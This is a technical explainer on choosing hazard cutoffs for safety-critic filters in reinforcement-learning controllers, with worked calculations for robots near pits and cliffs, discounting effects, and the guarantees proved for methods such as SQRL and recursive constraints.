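# Choosing Hazard Thresholds for Safe Learned Policies

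## Hazard values and what a cutoff does to a policy

A hazard threshold, or cutoff, limits the actions of a controller that has learned its behaviour from experience. Engineers train a second network to estimate how likely each available action is to end in failure, and the system blocks any action whose estimate is above the cutoff. Researchers have applied the idea to walking robots, robot hands and simulated insulin dosing. A machine with a low cutoff keeps well away from danger and may take a longer route instead of the short cuts it would take with a high cutoff.

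The method belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error. At each step, the controller observes a state, such as the robot's position and speed, and takes an action, such as a step to the left. It then receives a new state and a numerical reward from the environment. A policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. The goal of training is to find a policy that earns a high total reward. A value function estimates how much reward a policy will collect from a given state onward.

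### A robot, a pit and a detour

A simulated world from *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) is a useful running example. A robot must reach a goal while random noise disturbs its every movement. A narrow bridge leads straight to the goal between two lava pits, and falling into one ends the run. The robot can also walk around the pits, which takes longer but carries no risk of falling.

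*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes a grid world where a car crashes with probability 0.1 each time it enters a hazardous cell. The direct road takes 8 steps, crosses three such cells and earns an expected reward of 20.4. The detour takes 26 steps and always earns 14. Suppose the robot faces the same choice, with a bridge of three planks and a 0.1 probability of falling each time it steps onto one. A policy trained on reward alone will take the bridge, since 20.4 is more than 14, and the robot will fall in about 27% of runs.

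In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) proposed marking certain states as error states, here called failure states, and tracking the probability of entering one separately. They preferred this to the obvious remedy, a large penalty for falling, because with a penalty the designer still doesn't know how probable failure is. They also thought it inappropriate, in a chemical plant that might explode, to measure human lives and the plant's yield on the same scale.

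### The hazard value and its recursion

That probability is the hazard value. Write H(s, a) for the hazard value of action a in state s: the probability that the run ends in a failure state if the robot takes a now and follows some stated policy afterwards. Write V(s) for the hazard value of a state before the policy has picked its action. Then:

- V(s) = 1 if s is a failure state, and V(s) = 0 if s is a safe end, such as the goal.
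- Otherwise V(s) is the average of H(s, a) over the actions that the policy may pick in s.
- H(s, a) is the expected value of V(s′), where s′ is the state that follows.

The calculation for the bridge starts at the far side and works backwards. Stepping onto the third plank has a hazard value of 0.1, because the robot is safe once across. Stepping onto the second has a value of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and stepping onto the first has a value of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271.

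In real systems the probabilities are rarely known, so engineers fit a network, the safety critic, to recorded transitions. For each transition, training moves the critic's output toward a target, which is 1 if failure followed and otherwise the critic's own output for the next step. Over many passes, the critic's output rises first for states at the edge of a pit and then for the states that lead there.

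Fixing the hazard value at zero at safe ends matters more than it seems to. If the robot can wander forever without falling or finishing, any constant hazard value along its path satisfies the recursion. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, ran into this problem with a simulated one-legged hopping robot. When they trained a network with failures as its only fixed signal, it classed every state as unsafe, including the nearly one in four that repeated simulation had shown to be safe.

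Many systems also use a safety discount, a factor below 1 that multiplies the hazard value once for every step between the present and the failure, so that distant failures count less. The discount steadies learning and keeps the estimate informative for a machine that runs indefinitely and will almost surely fail eventually. However, the discounted value is no longer a probability. Geibel and Wysotzki noted that it can never exceed the true probability, and it can be far lower. At a discount of 0.9, a certain failure 50 steps away has a hazard value of about 0.005. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the same concern, that the value of an unsafe state can become so small that a learned approximation misclassifies it.

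Medical statisticians use the word "hazard" differently. *Survival prediction models* (Suresh, Severn and Ghosh, 2022) explains that in survival analysis it means the risk of the event at a given time for someone who has not yet had it. Both that paper and *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* (Piller, Orsini and colleagues, 2026) give the probability of surviving j discrete time steps as the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hⱼ). On the bridge, this hazard rate is 0.1 at every plank, while the hazard value at the start is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. Anyone who mistakes the per-step rate for the probability over the whole run will underestimate the danger, and the error grows with the length of the run.

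### The filter rule

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, write out the whole rule for a controller with a finite list of actions. With c for the cutoff, it goes as follows:

1. Keep every action whose hazard value H(s, a) is at most c.
2. Among those, take the action that is best for the task.
3. If no action passes, take the one with the lowest hazard value.

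When actions are continuous, such as the torques in a robot's joints, the system cannot list them all. Srinivasan and colleagues draw a batch of candidates from the task policy, discard those above the cutoff and sample from the rest in proportion to the probabilities the task policy gives them. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) draw up to 100 candidates and take the least hazardous of those that pass, which is more cautious than the cutoff requires.

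Designs differ most in what happens when no action passes the cutoff. In *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), a separate recovery policy, trained only to lower the hazard value, takes over as soon as the task policy proposes an action above the cutoff, without any search for a second-best task action. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) starts from another common design, a filter that changes the proposed action as little as safety allows. That problem has no solution when no action is safe, so *FAITH* instead minimizes the sum of two penalties, one for departing from the proposal and a much heavier one for predicted harm. This moves the filter towards the least harmful action. Under a strong push, the paper's humanoid robot gives up its balance and falls away from the person beside it.

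At a cutoff of c = 1, every action passes, because no probability exceeds 1, and the task policy runs unchanged. As c approaches 0, there may be no action that passes in a noisy world. Step 3 of the rule then picks the least hazardous action, which is often to stand still. Srinivasan and colleagues saw something similar in their experiments. When no candidate action passed, the robot typically steadied itself and gave up most of the reward for the rest of the run.

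### Which policy acts afterwards

The definition above doesn't specify which policy the robot is assumed to follow after the present action. It could be the task policy, the fallback policy, or the filtered policy, which is the behaviour that results from applying the cutoff. This choice can completely change how a robot behaves, even if the cutoff stays the same.

In this example, the robot is at the near end of the bridge and the cutoff is 0.2. We assume that the task policy always heads for the bridge, even after one step towards the detour. We also assume that the fallback policy stops the robot where it stands, and that a robot standing still cannot fall.

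| Policy assumed afterwards | Hazard value of the first plank | Hazard value of a step towards the detour | Result at a cutoff of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy | 0.271 | 0.271 | No action passes |
| Fallback policy | 0.1 | 0 | The robot crosses and falls in 27% of runs |
| Filtered policy | 0.271 | 0 | The robot keeps off the bridge |

Hazard values for the task policy are too pessimistic here, because they rate a careful step as dangerous if the task policy would follow it with reckless ones. Srinivasan and colleagues describe this effect and therefore define their critic under the filtered policy. This definition is circular, because the filter and the critic depend on each other. They train the two together, using recent runs of the filtered policy as the critic's data. Thananjeyan and colleagues likewise train their critic on the combined behaviour of task and recovery policies.

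Hazard values for the fallback policy measure only whether the robot could still save itself after one more step. Each plank passes that test with a hazard value of 0.1, but three planks together bring the risk to 0.271, which is above the cutoff. The approach suits systems where a good fallback makes the remaining risk close to zero.

Even the filtered policy may not reach the goal. After the filter turns the robot away from the bridge, an unchanged task policy will send it straight back, and the robot can end up moving back and forth. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work on control systems encountered this "chattering" when the task policy did not account for the filter. The usual solution is to train the task policy with the filter in place, so that it learns the results of its proposed actions after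 filtering.

Names vary across this literature, and two papers that both speak of "risk" may be measuring different things.

| Work | Name for the estimate | Policy assumed afterwards | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geibel and Wysotzki | Risk | Any policy under study | ω, for the whole run |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Safety critic | Filtered policy | ε_safe |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Q_risk | Filtered policy | ε_risk |
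| Bharadhwaj and colleagues | Conservative safety critic | Task policy during training | ε per action, χ per run |
| Fontanari and colleagues | Probability of success | Fallback policy | 0.99, as a minimum |
| Zhang and colleagues | Peak harm | Best possible fallback policy | 0, less a safety margin |
| Liu and colleagues | Near-term risk | Behaviour in the training data | R_max |

Peak harm measures how bad the worst moment of the run will be, not how probable a violation is, and positive values mean a violation. It comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) surveys the field. In its full form, the theory is about whether the best possible control can avoid failure against the worst possible disturbance. The natural cutoff for peak harm is therefore zero, and a state that fails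 once in a million runs counts as unsafe, just like one that fails every time.

### The cutoff and the risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is a limit on how often real runs may fail, such as at most one run in a hundred ending in the pit. The people responsible for the machine set it, and anyone can count falls to check whether the machine meets it. A cutoff is a number that the system compares with a network's output many times in each run. The two are easy to confuse because both usually lie between 0 and 1. *MESA* (2021), for instance, describes its cutoff as the level of risk the agent is willing to take. Srinivasan and colleagues use one symbol both for the limit on the policy's overall risk and for the test on each action.

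They do have a proof that links the two, but it assumes, among other things, that the critic is exact, which a learned critic is not. Zhang and colleagues call theirs a practical estimate and not a formal certificate, because the safety discount and the network's errors both make it differ from the true value. Even with perfect estimates, the failure rate can exceed the cutoff. In the fallback example, every action passed at a cutoff of 0.2, and 27% of runs failed.

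Bharadhwaj and colleagues distinguish the tolerance from the cutoff. The tolerance, χ, is the acceptable probability of failure per run. They use it to compute a cutoff for each round of training, ε = (1 − γ)(χ − F), where γ is the discount factor and F is the average failure rate in the previous round. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 5% and a previous failure rate of 3%, the cutoff is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 1/250 of the tolerance. If the previous failure rate exceeds the tolerance, the cutoff is negative. No valid probability can fall below a negative cutoff, so the robot falls back on its least hazardous action at every step.

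Some failure tolerances cannot be met at any cutoff. Oh and colleagues require a failure probability of exactly zero because they consider a single catastrophe unacceptable, so their theory assumes the robot starts in a state from which it can stay safe forever. Geibel and Wysotzki considered it impossible in general to avoid error states completely, and noted that a strict enough limit may rule out every policy. Even when a tolerance is attainable, a team that accepts one fall in a hundred runs cannot simply set the cutoff to 0.01. It has to find out what failure rate each cutoff produces on its own robot, and how much longer the robot's path becomes in exchange.

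## Exact calculations of path length against clearance

A model with a single cliff or a single round pit is small enough to solve exactly. It needs no trained safety critic, so network errors don't obscure the effect of the cutoff. The figures below are illustrative calculations, not measurements, and the unit of length is one grid cell.

### From cutoff to clearance

Suppose a robot stands d cells from the edge of a cliff and tries to retreat. The ground is slippery, so each step moves the robot one cell away from the edge with probability 0.6 and one cell towards it with probability 0.4.

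Let r be the probability that the robot ever gets one cell closer to the edge than it is now. The ground is equally slippery everywhere, so r is the same at every distance. To fall from distance d, the robot must lose d cells one after another, which has probability r^d. On its next step, the robot loses a cell with probability 0.4. With probability 0.6 it gains a cell and must then lose two, which has probability r². So r = 0.4 + 0.6r², which has solutions 2/3 and 1. The robot moves away from the edge on average and may never come back, so r is 2/3 and the hazard value at distance d is (2/3)^d. Taking r = 1 would make every cell unsafe, which is the error that Fontanari and colleagues' network produced with the hopping robot.

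This calculation is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler wins or loses one dollar on each bet and stops when the money runs out. *Gambler's Ruin Problem* (Sigman, 2009) shows that a gambler who starts with i dollars and wins each bet with probability p above 0.5 eventually goes broke with probability (q/p)^i, where q = 1 − p. If p is 0.5 or less, ruin is certain.

A filter with cutoff c keeps the robot at distances d where (2/3)^d is at most c. The smallest such distance is ln(1/c) / ln(1.5), rounded up to a whole number of cells.

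| Cutoff | Clearance needed | Probability of falling from there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 cells | 19.8% |
| 0.05 | 8 cells | 3.9% |
| 0.01 | 12 cells | 0.8% |
| 0.001 | 18 cells | 0.07% |

Clearance therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/c. Before rounding, each tenfold cut in the cutoff adds about 5.7 cells, and lowering the cutoff from 0.02 to 0.01 adds as much clearance as lowering it from 0.8 to 0.4, because only the ratio of the old cutoff to the new one matters.

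The number of cells a cutoff requires depends heavily on how well the robot controls its steps. If it moves the right way with probability 0.9, cutoffs of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01 require 1, 2 and 3 cells. At 0.55, the same cutoffs require 9, 15 and 23 cells. At 0.5, no clearance is enough, because the robot will eventually fall no matter how far away it starts.

The logarithmic relationship also depends on the robot's tendency to move back from the edge. Suppose instead that steps in the two directions are equally likely, and that the robot is permanently safe once it is 100 cells from the edge. Sigman's formula for a gambler with a finite target then gives a robot d cells from the edge a 1 − d/100 probability of falling. The same three cutoffs, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01, now require clearances of 80, 95 and 99 cells, so the filter lets the robot act only when it is close to permanent safety.

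These hazard values assume a fallback policy in which the robot only retreats. As on the bridge, a robot whose task keeps it near the edge can face a total risk above the cutoff.

### From clearance to path length

In this example, a round pit of radius 2 is centred halfway between the start and the goal, which are 40 units apart. The straight line between them runs through the pit.

Keeping a given clearance from the pit is the same as avoiding a larger disc, whose radius R is the pit's radius plus the clearance. The shortest path follows a string pulled tight round that disc. It runs straight until it touches the disc, follows the rim for a while and leaves in another straight line. By Pythagoras, each straight part has length √(400 − R²). The path turns through an angle of 2·arcsin(R/20) along the rim, so its total length is

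L = 2√(400 − R²) + 2R·arcsin(R/20).

The table joins this formula to the cliff calculation, treating the pit's edge as if it were a straight cliff.

| Cutoff | Clearance | R | Path length | Increase over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 0 | 2 | 40.2 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 6 | 41.8 | 4.5% |
| 0.05 | 8 | 10 | 45.1 | 12.8% |
| 0.01 | 12 | 14 | 50.3 | 25.7% |
| 0.001 | 18 | 20 | 62.8 | 57.1% |

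The first 4 cells of clearance add 1.6 units to the path, while the step from 8 to 12 cells adds 5.2. For moderate clearances the extra length is close to R²/20. Since clearance grows with the logarithm of 1/c, the extra length grows roughly with the square of that logarithm. In this model a small clearance adds little to the path, and even a large one adds an acceptable amount until the enlarged disc reaches the start. At a clearance of 18 the start and the goal both lie on the rim of the disc, and with any cutoff below about 0.0007 the robot starts too close to the pit.

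Roboticists used this construction long before anyone trained safety critics. *The Visibility-Voronoi Complex* (Wein, van den Berg and Halperin, 2007) describes a planner that takes the preferred clearance as an input and guides a robot among polygonal obstacles. At a clearance of zero, the planner's map is the visibility graph, which consists of straight lines between obstacle corners with no obstacle in the way. Shortest paths run along these lines and touch the corners. As the clearance grows without limit, the map turns into the Voronoi diagram, whose lines run midway between neighbouring obstacles.

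### When a gap closes

Path length can jump as the cutoff changes. Suppose the single pit is replaced by two pits of radius 2, centred 7 units on either side of the straight line, with a gap 10 units wide between them. A robot that needs a clearance of 5 or less goes straight through and covers 40 units. Above 5, the enlarged pits overlap and the robot has to go round the outside. The shortest such path is 49.4 units long when the gap closes and 50.8 at a clearance of 6.

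By the cliff formula, a clearance of 5 satisfies a cutoff of 0.14, but a cutoff of 0.13 requires a clearance of 6. Every cutoff from 0.14 up to 1 gives the same path, but lowering the cutoff from 0.14 to 0.13 makes the path 27% longer. A team that tests a learned policy at only a few cutoffs could easily miss a jump like this.

The cliff formula also underestimates the hazard in the gap between the pits, because it counts only the nearest edge. A robot that retreats from one pit moves closer to the other. With the true hazard values, the gap would close at a cutoff higher than 0.13.

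*The Visibility–Voronoi Complex and its Applications* (2005), an earlier version of the work, describes a planner that enlarges every obstacle by the preferred clearance. This can block narrow passages, so the planner adds the midline of each blocked passage back to the map, with an optional penalty for the missing clearance. The robot can then use the passage if it shortens the path enough to justify the reduced clearance. A filter with a fixed cutoff would exclude the passage however long the detour.

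Wein and colleagues also avoid recomputing the map for each clearance. Their algorithm increases the clearance from zero and records the range of clearances over which each line on the map is usable. With n obstacle corners, lines appear or disappear on the order of n² times. Between these events, the map keeps its form and the paths along it change gradually. With the ranges stored, an ordinary graph search finds the path for any clearance.

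Another family of methods takes a finished path and pushes it away from obstacles. *Passage-traversing optimal path planning with sampling-based algorithms* (2025) notes that this local adjustment leaves the path in the same homotopy class, so it still passes each obstacle on the same side. The adjustment can centre the robot in a gap between obstacles, but it cannot reroute the robot around them.

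### Costs that combine length and clearance

Agarwal, Fox and Salzman (2017), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Computing High-Quality Paths amid Polygonal Obstacles*, object that requiring a minimum clearance does not quantify the trade-off between length and clearance, and that the resulting path may be very long. They instead minimize the reciprocal of the clearance, added up along the path, a measure that Wein and colleagues had proposed. A stretch of path 2 units from an obstacle then adds twice as much to the total as a stretch of the same length 4 units away.

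With this cost function, the best path around a single point is a logarithmic spiral, and the best path between two points equally far from a straight wall can be a circular arc. If the start and goal are on opposite sides of a point, each 20 units from it, the spiral becomes a semicircle of radius 20, which is 62.8 units long, compared with 40 for the straight line. The path's shape depends only on relative distances, so it is the same in millimetres or kilometres.

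The reciprocal cost falls too slowly with clearance to match the risk from the cliff. Moving from 4 cells to 12 reduces the probability of falling by a factor of about 26, but reduces the cost per unit of length only by a factor of 3. A planner using this cost therefore keeps taking longer detours after nearly all the danger has gone.

*A Little More, a Lot Better* (2010) describes an adjustable version of this cost, which raises the reciprocal of clearance to a power k. At k = 0 the cost is the path length. As k grows without limit, the best path becomes the one whose narrowest point is as wide as possible. The designer can vary k to trade path length against clearance, but there is no established relation between k and the probability of failure.

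Some planners compute every reasonable compromise between length and clearance and leave the choice open. A path is Pareto-optimal if every shorter path has less clearance and every path with more clearance is longer. *Complete Path Planning That Simultaneously Optimizes Length and Clearance* (Sakcak and LaValle, 2021) proves that even point and disc obstacles in a plane can give uncountably many Pareto-optimal paths. With the single pit, for example, every clearance between 0 and 18 has its own shortest path, which gets longer as the clearance increases. The paper's algorithm still stores the whole set in a finite data structure, from which the robot can pick a path during a run.

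### Three routes and the cutoffs that select them

Many practical choices are between a few distinct routes. Suppose a robot at a fork must commit to one of three routes, each with a constant probability of failure per step. If a route has n steps and a failure probability of h per step, its hazard value at the fork is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. The task policy selects the shortest route that passes the cutoff.

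| Route | Steps | Failure per step | Hazard value at the fork | Cutoffs that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 0.05 | 18.5% | 0.186 and above |
| Middle | 8 | 0.01 | 7.7% | 0.078 to 0.185 |
| Long | 14 | 0.001 | 1.4% | 0.014 to 0.077 |

A cutoff of 0.2 therefore selects the short route, 0.1 the middle one and 0.05 the long one. At 0.01 no route meets the cutoff, so the robot takes the long route as the least hazardous action, or stays at the fork if that is allowed. The remaining risk only falls after the robot sets off, so a route that meets the cutoff at the fork also meets it at every later step.

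Changing the cutoff between two boundaries has no effect. The robot fails in 7.7% of runs at cutoffs of both 0.18 and 0.08. At 0.07 the failure rate drops to 1.4%, which is one fifth of the cutoff. Going from the short route to the middle one lowers the failure probability by 2.7 percentage points per extra step, while going from the middle route to the long one lowers it by only about 1.1 points per extra step.

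Using the leftover allowance can shorten the average path. If the people responsible accept failure in 5% of runs, the robot could take the middle route in 57% of runs and the long route in the rest. It would meet the tolerance exactly and average 10.6 steps instead of 14. A fixed cutoff at the fork always picks the same route, so it cannot produce this mixture.

The most common alternative to a limit on risk is a weighted sum, in which the planner multiplies each cost by a weight and minimizes the total. Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*, point out that weighted sums miss some of the best compromises. If the Pareto-optimal solutions form a curve with a dent in it, no choice of weights selects a solution inside the dent.

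Raising the middle route's failure probability per step from 0.01 to 0.016 produces such a dent. Its total failure probability becomes 12.1%. The middle route still takes 6 steps fewer than the long route and is still clearly safer than the short one, but it now lies above the straight line that joins the other two on a graph of risk against length. The short route wins when the penalty for failure is low, the long route wins when it is high, and no penalty makes the middle route the best choice. Any cutoff between 0.122 and 0.185 selects the middle route.

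This affects algorithms that search for a safe policy by adjusting weights. Geibel and Wysotzki give risk a fixed weight and raise the weight on reward until the risk exceeds the limit. With a limit of 15%, such a search would start on the long route, jump to the short one, whose risk of 18.5% is too high, and return to the long route. It would miss the 8-step route, which is also within the limit.

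Razzaq and colleagues instead let the user set upper bounds on all costs but one, which their planner then minimizes. Finding the shortest route under a cutoff is the same kind of problem. The planner grows a tree of possible movements and keeps several partial paths in each neighbourhood. Earlier planners of this type keep only the lowest-cost partial path, which may already be so close to the bound on another cost that it cannot be completed within the bounds.

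### What a safety discount does to the cutoff

All these hazard values are true probabilities. Geibel and Wysotzki prove that the probability of failure equals the expected sum of a cost that is 1 once if the run fails and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of exactly 1. With a safety discount of 0.9, a failure on the k-th step counts as only 0.9 to the power k, and the three routes look like this:

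| Route | True failure probability | Hazard value at a discount of 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 18.5% | 0.144 | 0.78 |
| Middle | 7.7% | 0.0498 | 0.64 |
| Long | 1.4% | 0.0069 | 0.50 |

At a cutoff of 0.05, the middle route now narrowly passes, and the robot takes it because it is shorter than the long route. The actual risk of failure on the middle route is 7.7%, although an engineer might read the cutoff as a 5% risk.

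Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, explain that discounting future rewards by a factor γ gives the same values as leaving them undiscounted in a world where each step has a 1 − γ chance of ending the run. Ending early forfeits later rewards, but it also lowers a hazard value, because a run that has ended can no longer fail. The discounted figure of 0.0498 is the exact failure probability in an imaginary world where the run has a 10% chance of stopping harmlessly before each step. Even without any failures, only 43% of runs in that world would take the eighth step.

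Rescaling the cutoff does not solve the problem, because the discount reduces the three hazard values by different proportions. The longer route looks too safe relative to the shorter one, since more of its risk lies far ahead. A discount closer to 1 helps. At 0.99, the middle route has a hazard value of 0.074, so a cutoff of 0.05 correctly rules it out.

The same discount moves the robot closer to the cliff. With a factor of 0.9, r falls from 2/3 to about 0.49, and cutoffs of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01 require clearances of 3, 5 and 7 cells instead of 4, 8 and 12. The true probabilities of falling from those distances are 29.6%, 13.2% and 5.9%, so the real risk at the strictest cutoff is almost six times the cutoff itself.

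### Risk that grows with time

So far, detours have added steps but made the route safer. This no longer holds when every step carries its own risk, such as a motor failure or a collision with a passing vehicle. Adding an independent 2% risk to each step of the three routes changes their safety ranking.

| Route | Steps | Total risk before | Total risk with 2% added per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 18.5% | 24.9% |
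| Middle | 8 | 7.7% | 21.5% |
| Long | 14 | 1.4% | 25.7% |

The long detour was by far the safest route but is now the most dangerous, and no cutoff selects it. The short route passes at cutoffs of 0.25 and above, and the middle route is chosen just below that. Under a cutoff of 0.21 no route passes, though the middle route is still the least hazardous. The long route is the safest only when the added risk is below about 1.1% per step. The middle route is the safest from there to about 3.1%, and the short route is the safest above that.

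With the round pit, too, total risk falls and then rises as clearance increases. Suppose the robot faces the fall probability from the cliff table once, plus a background risk of 0.2% per unit of path length. Its total risk is 26.2% at a clearance of 4, 12.2% at 8 and 10.3% at 12. At 18 it rises to 11.9%, because the extra 12.6 units of walking add more risk than the greater distance from the pit removes. No whole-cell clearance brings the total below 10.3%, so this robot cannot meet a 10% tolerance at any cutoff.

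An undiscounted hazard value that covers the whole run accounts for this automatically, provided that background failures count as failures. A rule based on distance from obstacles does not, and a critic trained only on falls into the pit does not either if the robot can also break down on the way.

Shorter movements can also be safer for robot arms. *Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (2026), a set of test problems for planners with several objectives, includes networks of collision-free movements for a Panda arm. For the two-objective version, the paper reports a correlation of 0.38 between a movement's length and its clearance cost. Longer movements thus tend to have higher clearance costs, but the correlation is moderate and applies to single movements, not complete paths.

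The experiment closest to the three routes is Pathworld, which Fedus and colleagues devised to study risk over different lengths of time. The agent chooses one of several paths. Path i takes i² steps and ends with a reward of i, so longer paths give larger rewards but expose the agent to danger for longer. In each run the environment draws a hidden hazard rate λ, and the agent dies at each step with probability 1 − e^(−λ). The rate follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05, so the agent survives path i with probability 1/(1 + 0.05i²).

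| Path | Steps | Probability of dying | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.8% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 4 | 16.7% | 1.67 |
| 3 | 9 | 31.0% | 2.07 |
| 4 | 16 | 44.4% | 2.22 |
| 5 | 25 | 55.6% | 2.22 |
| 6 | 36 | 64.3% | 2.14 |

An agent that maximizes expected reward is indifferent between paths 4 and 5, and dies in about half of its runs. Fedus and colleagues did not use a cutoff, but a cutoff of 0.2 would leave only paths 1 and 2, 0.05 would leave only path 1, and 0.01 would leave none. Lowering the cutoff shortens the agent's path here, whereas it lengthened the robot's path around the pit.

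Pathworld also shows why an average hazard rate is not enough to calculate a hazard value. If λ were 0.05 in every run, the agent would die on the 25-step path with probability 71.3%. When λ varies from run to run around the same mean, the probability is 55.6%, because the agent has a good chance of surviving in the runs where the rate is low. A designer who used the average in the formula for a constant rate would reject some paths that are safe enough.

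Fedus and colleagues trained agents in Pathworld without any danger and compared the agents' estimates of each path's value with the true values under danger. An agent whose discounting matched the actual distribution of the hazard rate λ had a mean squared error of 0.002. The best agent with a single ordinary discount factor, 0.975, had an error of 0.566. It picked the right path, but its estimates for the other paths were inaccurate, which would matter for a filter that has to judge every option. The matched agent was given the distribution in advance. Its error rose to 0.493 when the researchers gave it twice the true mean rate, and to 0.814 when they gave it half.

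## What has been proved about the failures a cutoff permits

From here on, we assume the hazard values are exact. Even then, the failure rate a cutoff permits depends on which policy those values describe.

### Exact values for the filtered policy

The proof is shortest when the hazard values describe the filtered policy itself. If at least one action passes in the start state, every action the filter allows there has a hazard value of at most c. The probability V that a run from the start state ends in failure is an average of these values, so it is also at most c. At a cutoff of 0.3, the robot is allowed to cross the bridge because the first plank has a hazard value of 0.271, and the robot falls in 27.1% of runs.

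This argument uses only the first decision. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of leaving the robot on a ledge where even the best action fails half the time, and is otherwise harmless. Its hazard value is 0.05, so it passes a cutoff of 0.05. A robot that lands on the ledge faces a 50% risk, ten times the cutoff, but the bound on the whole run still holds because the first action's hazard value already included that risk. If no action passes the cutoff at the start, there is no bound.

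### The lemma behind SQRL

Srinivasan and colleagues call their system SQRL, for safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning. Their Lemma 1 covers any policy that never takes an action above the cutoff. It states that the discounted probability of a future failure is at most the cutoff. They make four assumptions, for the analysis but not for their experiments:

1. The critic gives the true discounted hazard value for every state and action the robot has experienced.
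2. Any action that can lead straight into a failure state does so with a probability above the cutoff.
3. The critic's training data cover every state and action that the robot meets on its new task.
4. Every safe state has an action with some chance of leading to another safe state.

The detailed proof is by contradiction. If the filtered policy's discounted failure probability were above the cutoff, the robot would at some point take an action that can lead directly to failure. By assumption 2, that action fails with a probability above the cutoff. The critic's estimate for it would therefore be above the cutoff, and the filter would have blocked it.

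Assumption 2 excludes the small risks that a cutoff is meant to limit. Each plank of the bridge has a 0.1 probability of a fall, so the bridge violates the assumption at a cutoff of 0.2. When the assumption holds, the filter is supposed to block every action that could cause immediate failure, so a robot that always has a permitted action would never fail. The averaging argument above gives the same bound without this assumption if the critic is exact for the filtered policy.

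The safety discount also leaves a gap in the proof. The hazard value multiplies the chance of failure on the next step by the discount, so the filter rejects an immediate risk only if it exceeds the cutoff divided by the discount. With SQRL's default cutoff of 0.1 and discount of 0.7, that level is 0.143. An action with a 12% chance of immediate failure satisfies assumption 2, but its hazard value is 0.084, so it passes. Assumption 4 is also too weak to ensure that any action passes the cutoff, because an action that fails 99 times in 100 satisfies it.

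The lemma also bounds only discounted failure. With the default settings, an action that makes failure certain seven steps later has a hazard value of 0.7⁷, or about 0.082. The action passes the cutoff without contradicting the lemma, but every run that includes it fails.

Srinivasan and colleagues extend the result to new tasks. They train the critic on an easier task and keep the filter in place while the robot learns a harder one. The critic from the first phase describes the old filtered policy, but the new policy may take small permitted risks more often. The theorem avoids this problem only because assumption 2 rules out small risks. The critic they trained also differs from the one in the lemma. Its training targets use next actions sampled from the unfiltered task policy, because early in training the critic was so pessimistic that it rejected most safe actions.

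### When the circular definition has no solution

*Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2022) shows that a critic and a filter defined in terms of each other sometimes have no solution, because no policy is consistent with its own hazard values. In the paper's example, a robot moves between two positions, with a failure state to their left and a goal to their right. In the left-hand position, the robot chooses a direction and moves that way with probability 0.7 and the other way with probability 0.3. In the right-hand position, it has no choice, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 or slips back with probability 0.7. The robot loses one point per step, so the task policy goes left, where failure soon ends the run.

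| Policy assumed afterwards | Hazard value of left | Hazard value of right | Result at a cutoff of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.82 | 0.59 | Left passes, so the robot switches to left |
| Always left | 0.89 | 0.73 | Left fails the test, so the robot switches to right |

Training alternates between the two policies forever. SQRL chooses at random among the permitted actions, but this does not always prevent the alternation. If the task policy goes left half the time, going left has a hazard value of 0.86 while the filter permits it and 0.82 while the filter blocks it.

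Lee and colleagues propose recursive constraints as a remedy. They calculate each action's failure probability over one step, then two, and so on, and keep only the actions that pass at every horizon. The calculation has a fixed starting point because the one-step probability does not depend on any later policy. An action that fails once is permanently excluded, so the list of permitted actions can only shrink and must eventually stop changing. In the example, going left has a value of 0.70 over one or two steps and 0.847 over three or four. It fails the test at five steps, with a value of 0.878.

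The method is cautious because the calculation at each horizon assumes a policy that has passed fewer tests than the final one and is typically riskier. It can therefore permanently exclude an action that the final policy would have made safe. On a grid with a cliff, where half of all moves went in a random direction, the ordinary method wrongly rated its policy as safe over a wide range of cutoffs around 0.8. Recursive constraints produced stable policies with no such violations.

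Lee and colleagues apply their cutoff in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts such constraints with the standard formulation, which limits only the expected cost averaged over start states. Suppose half of all runs start beside a pit and fail 10% of the time, while the other half never fail. The average failure rate is 5%, so the system meets a 5% limit on the average, even though the risk beside the pit is twice that limit.

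### Risks that the robot can take again

The bound on the whole run no longer holds when the hazard values describe the fallback policy, because each value accounts for only one more task action. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of immediate failure and otherwise returns the robot to where it was, and the fallback policy can keep it perfectly safe there. The action's hazard value is 0.05, so it passes a cutoff of 0.05. It passes again the next time, because the robot's state doesn't record the earlier risk. The probability that the robot has failed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, after 20 repetitions and 95% after 60.

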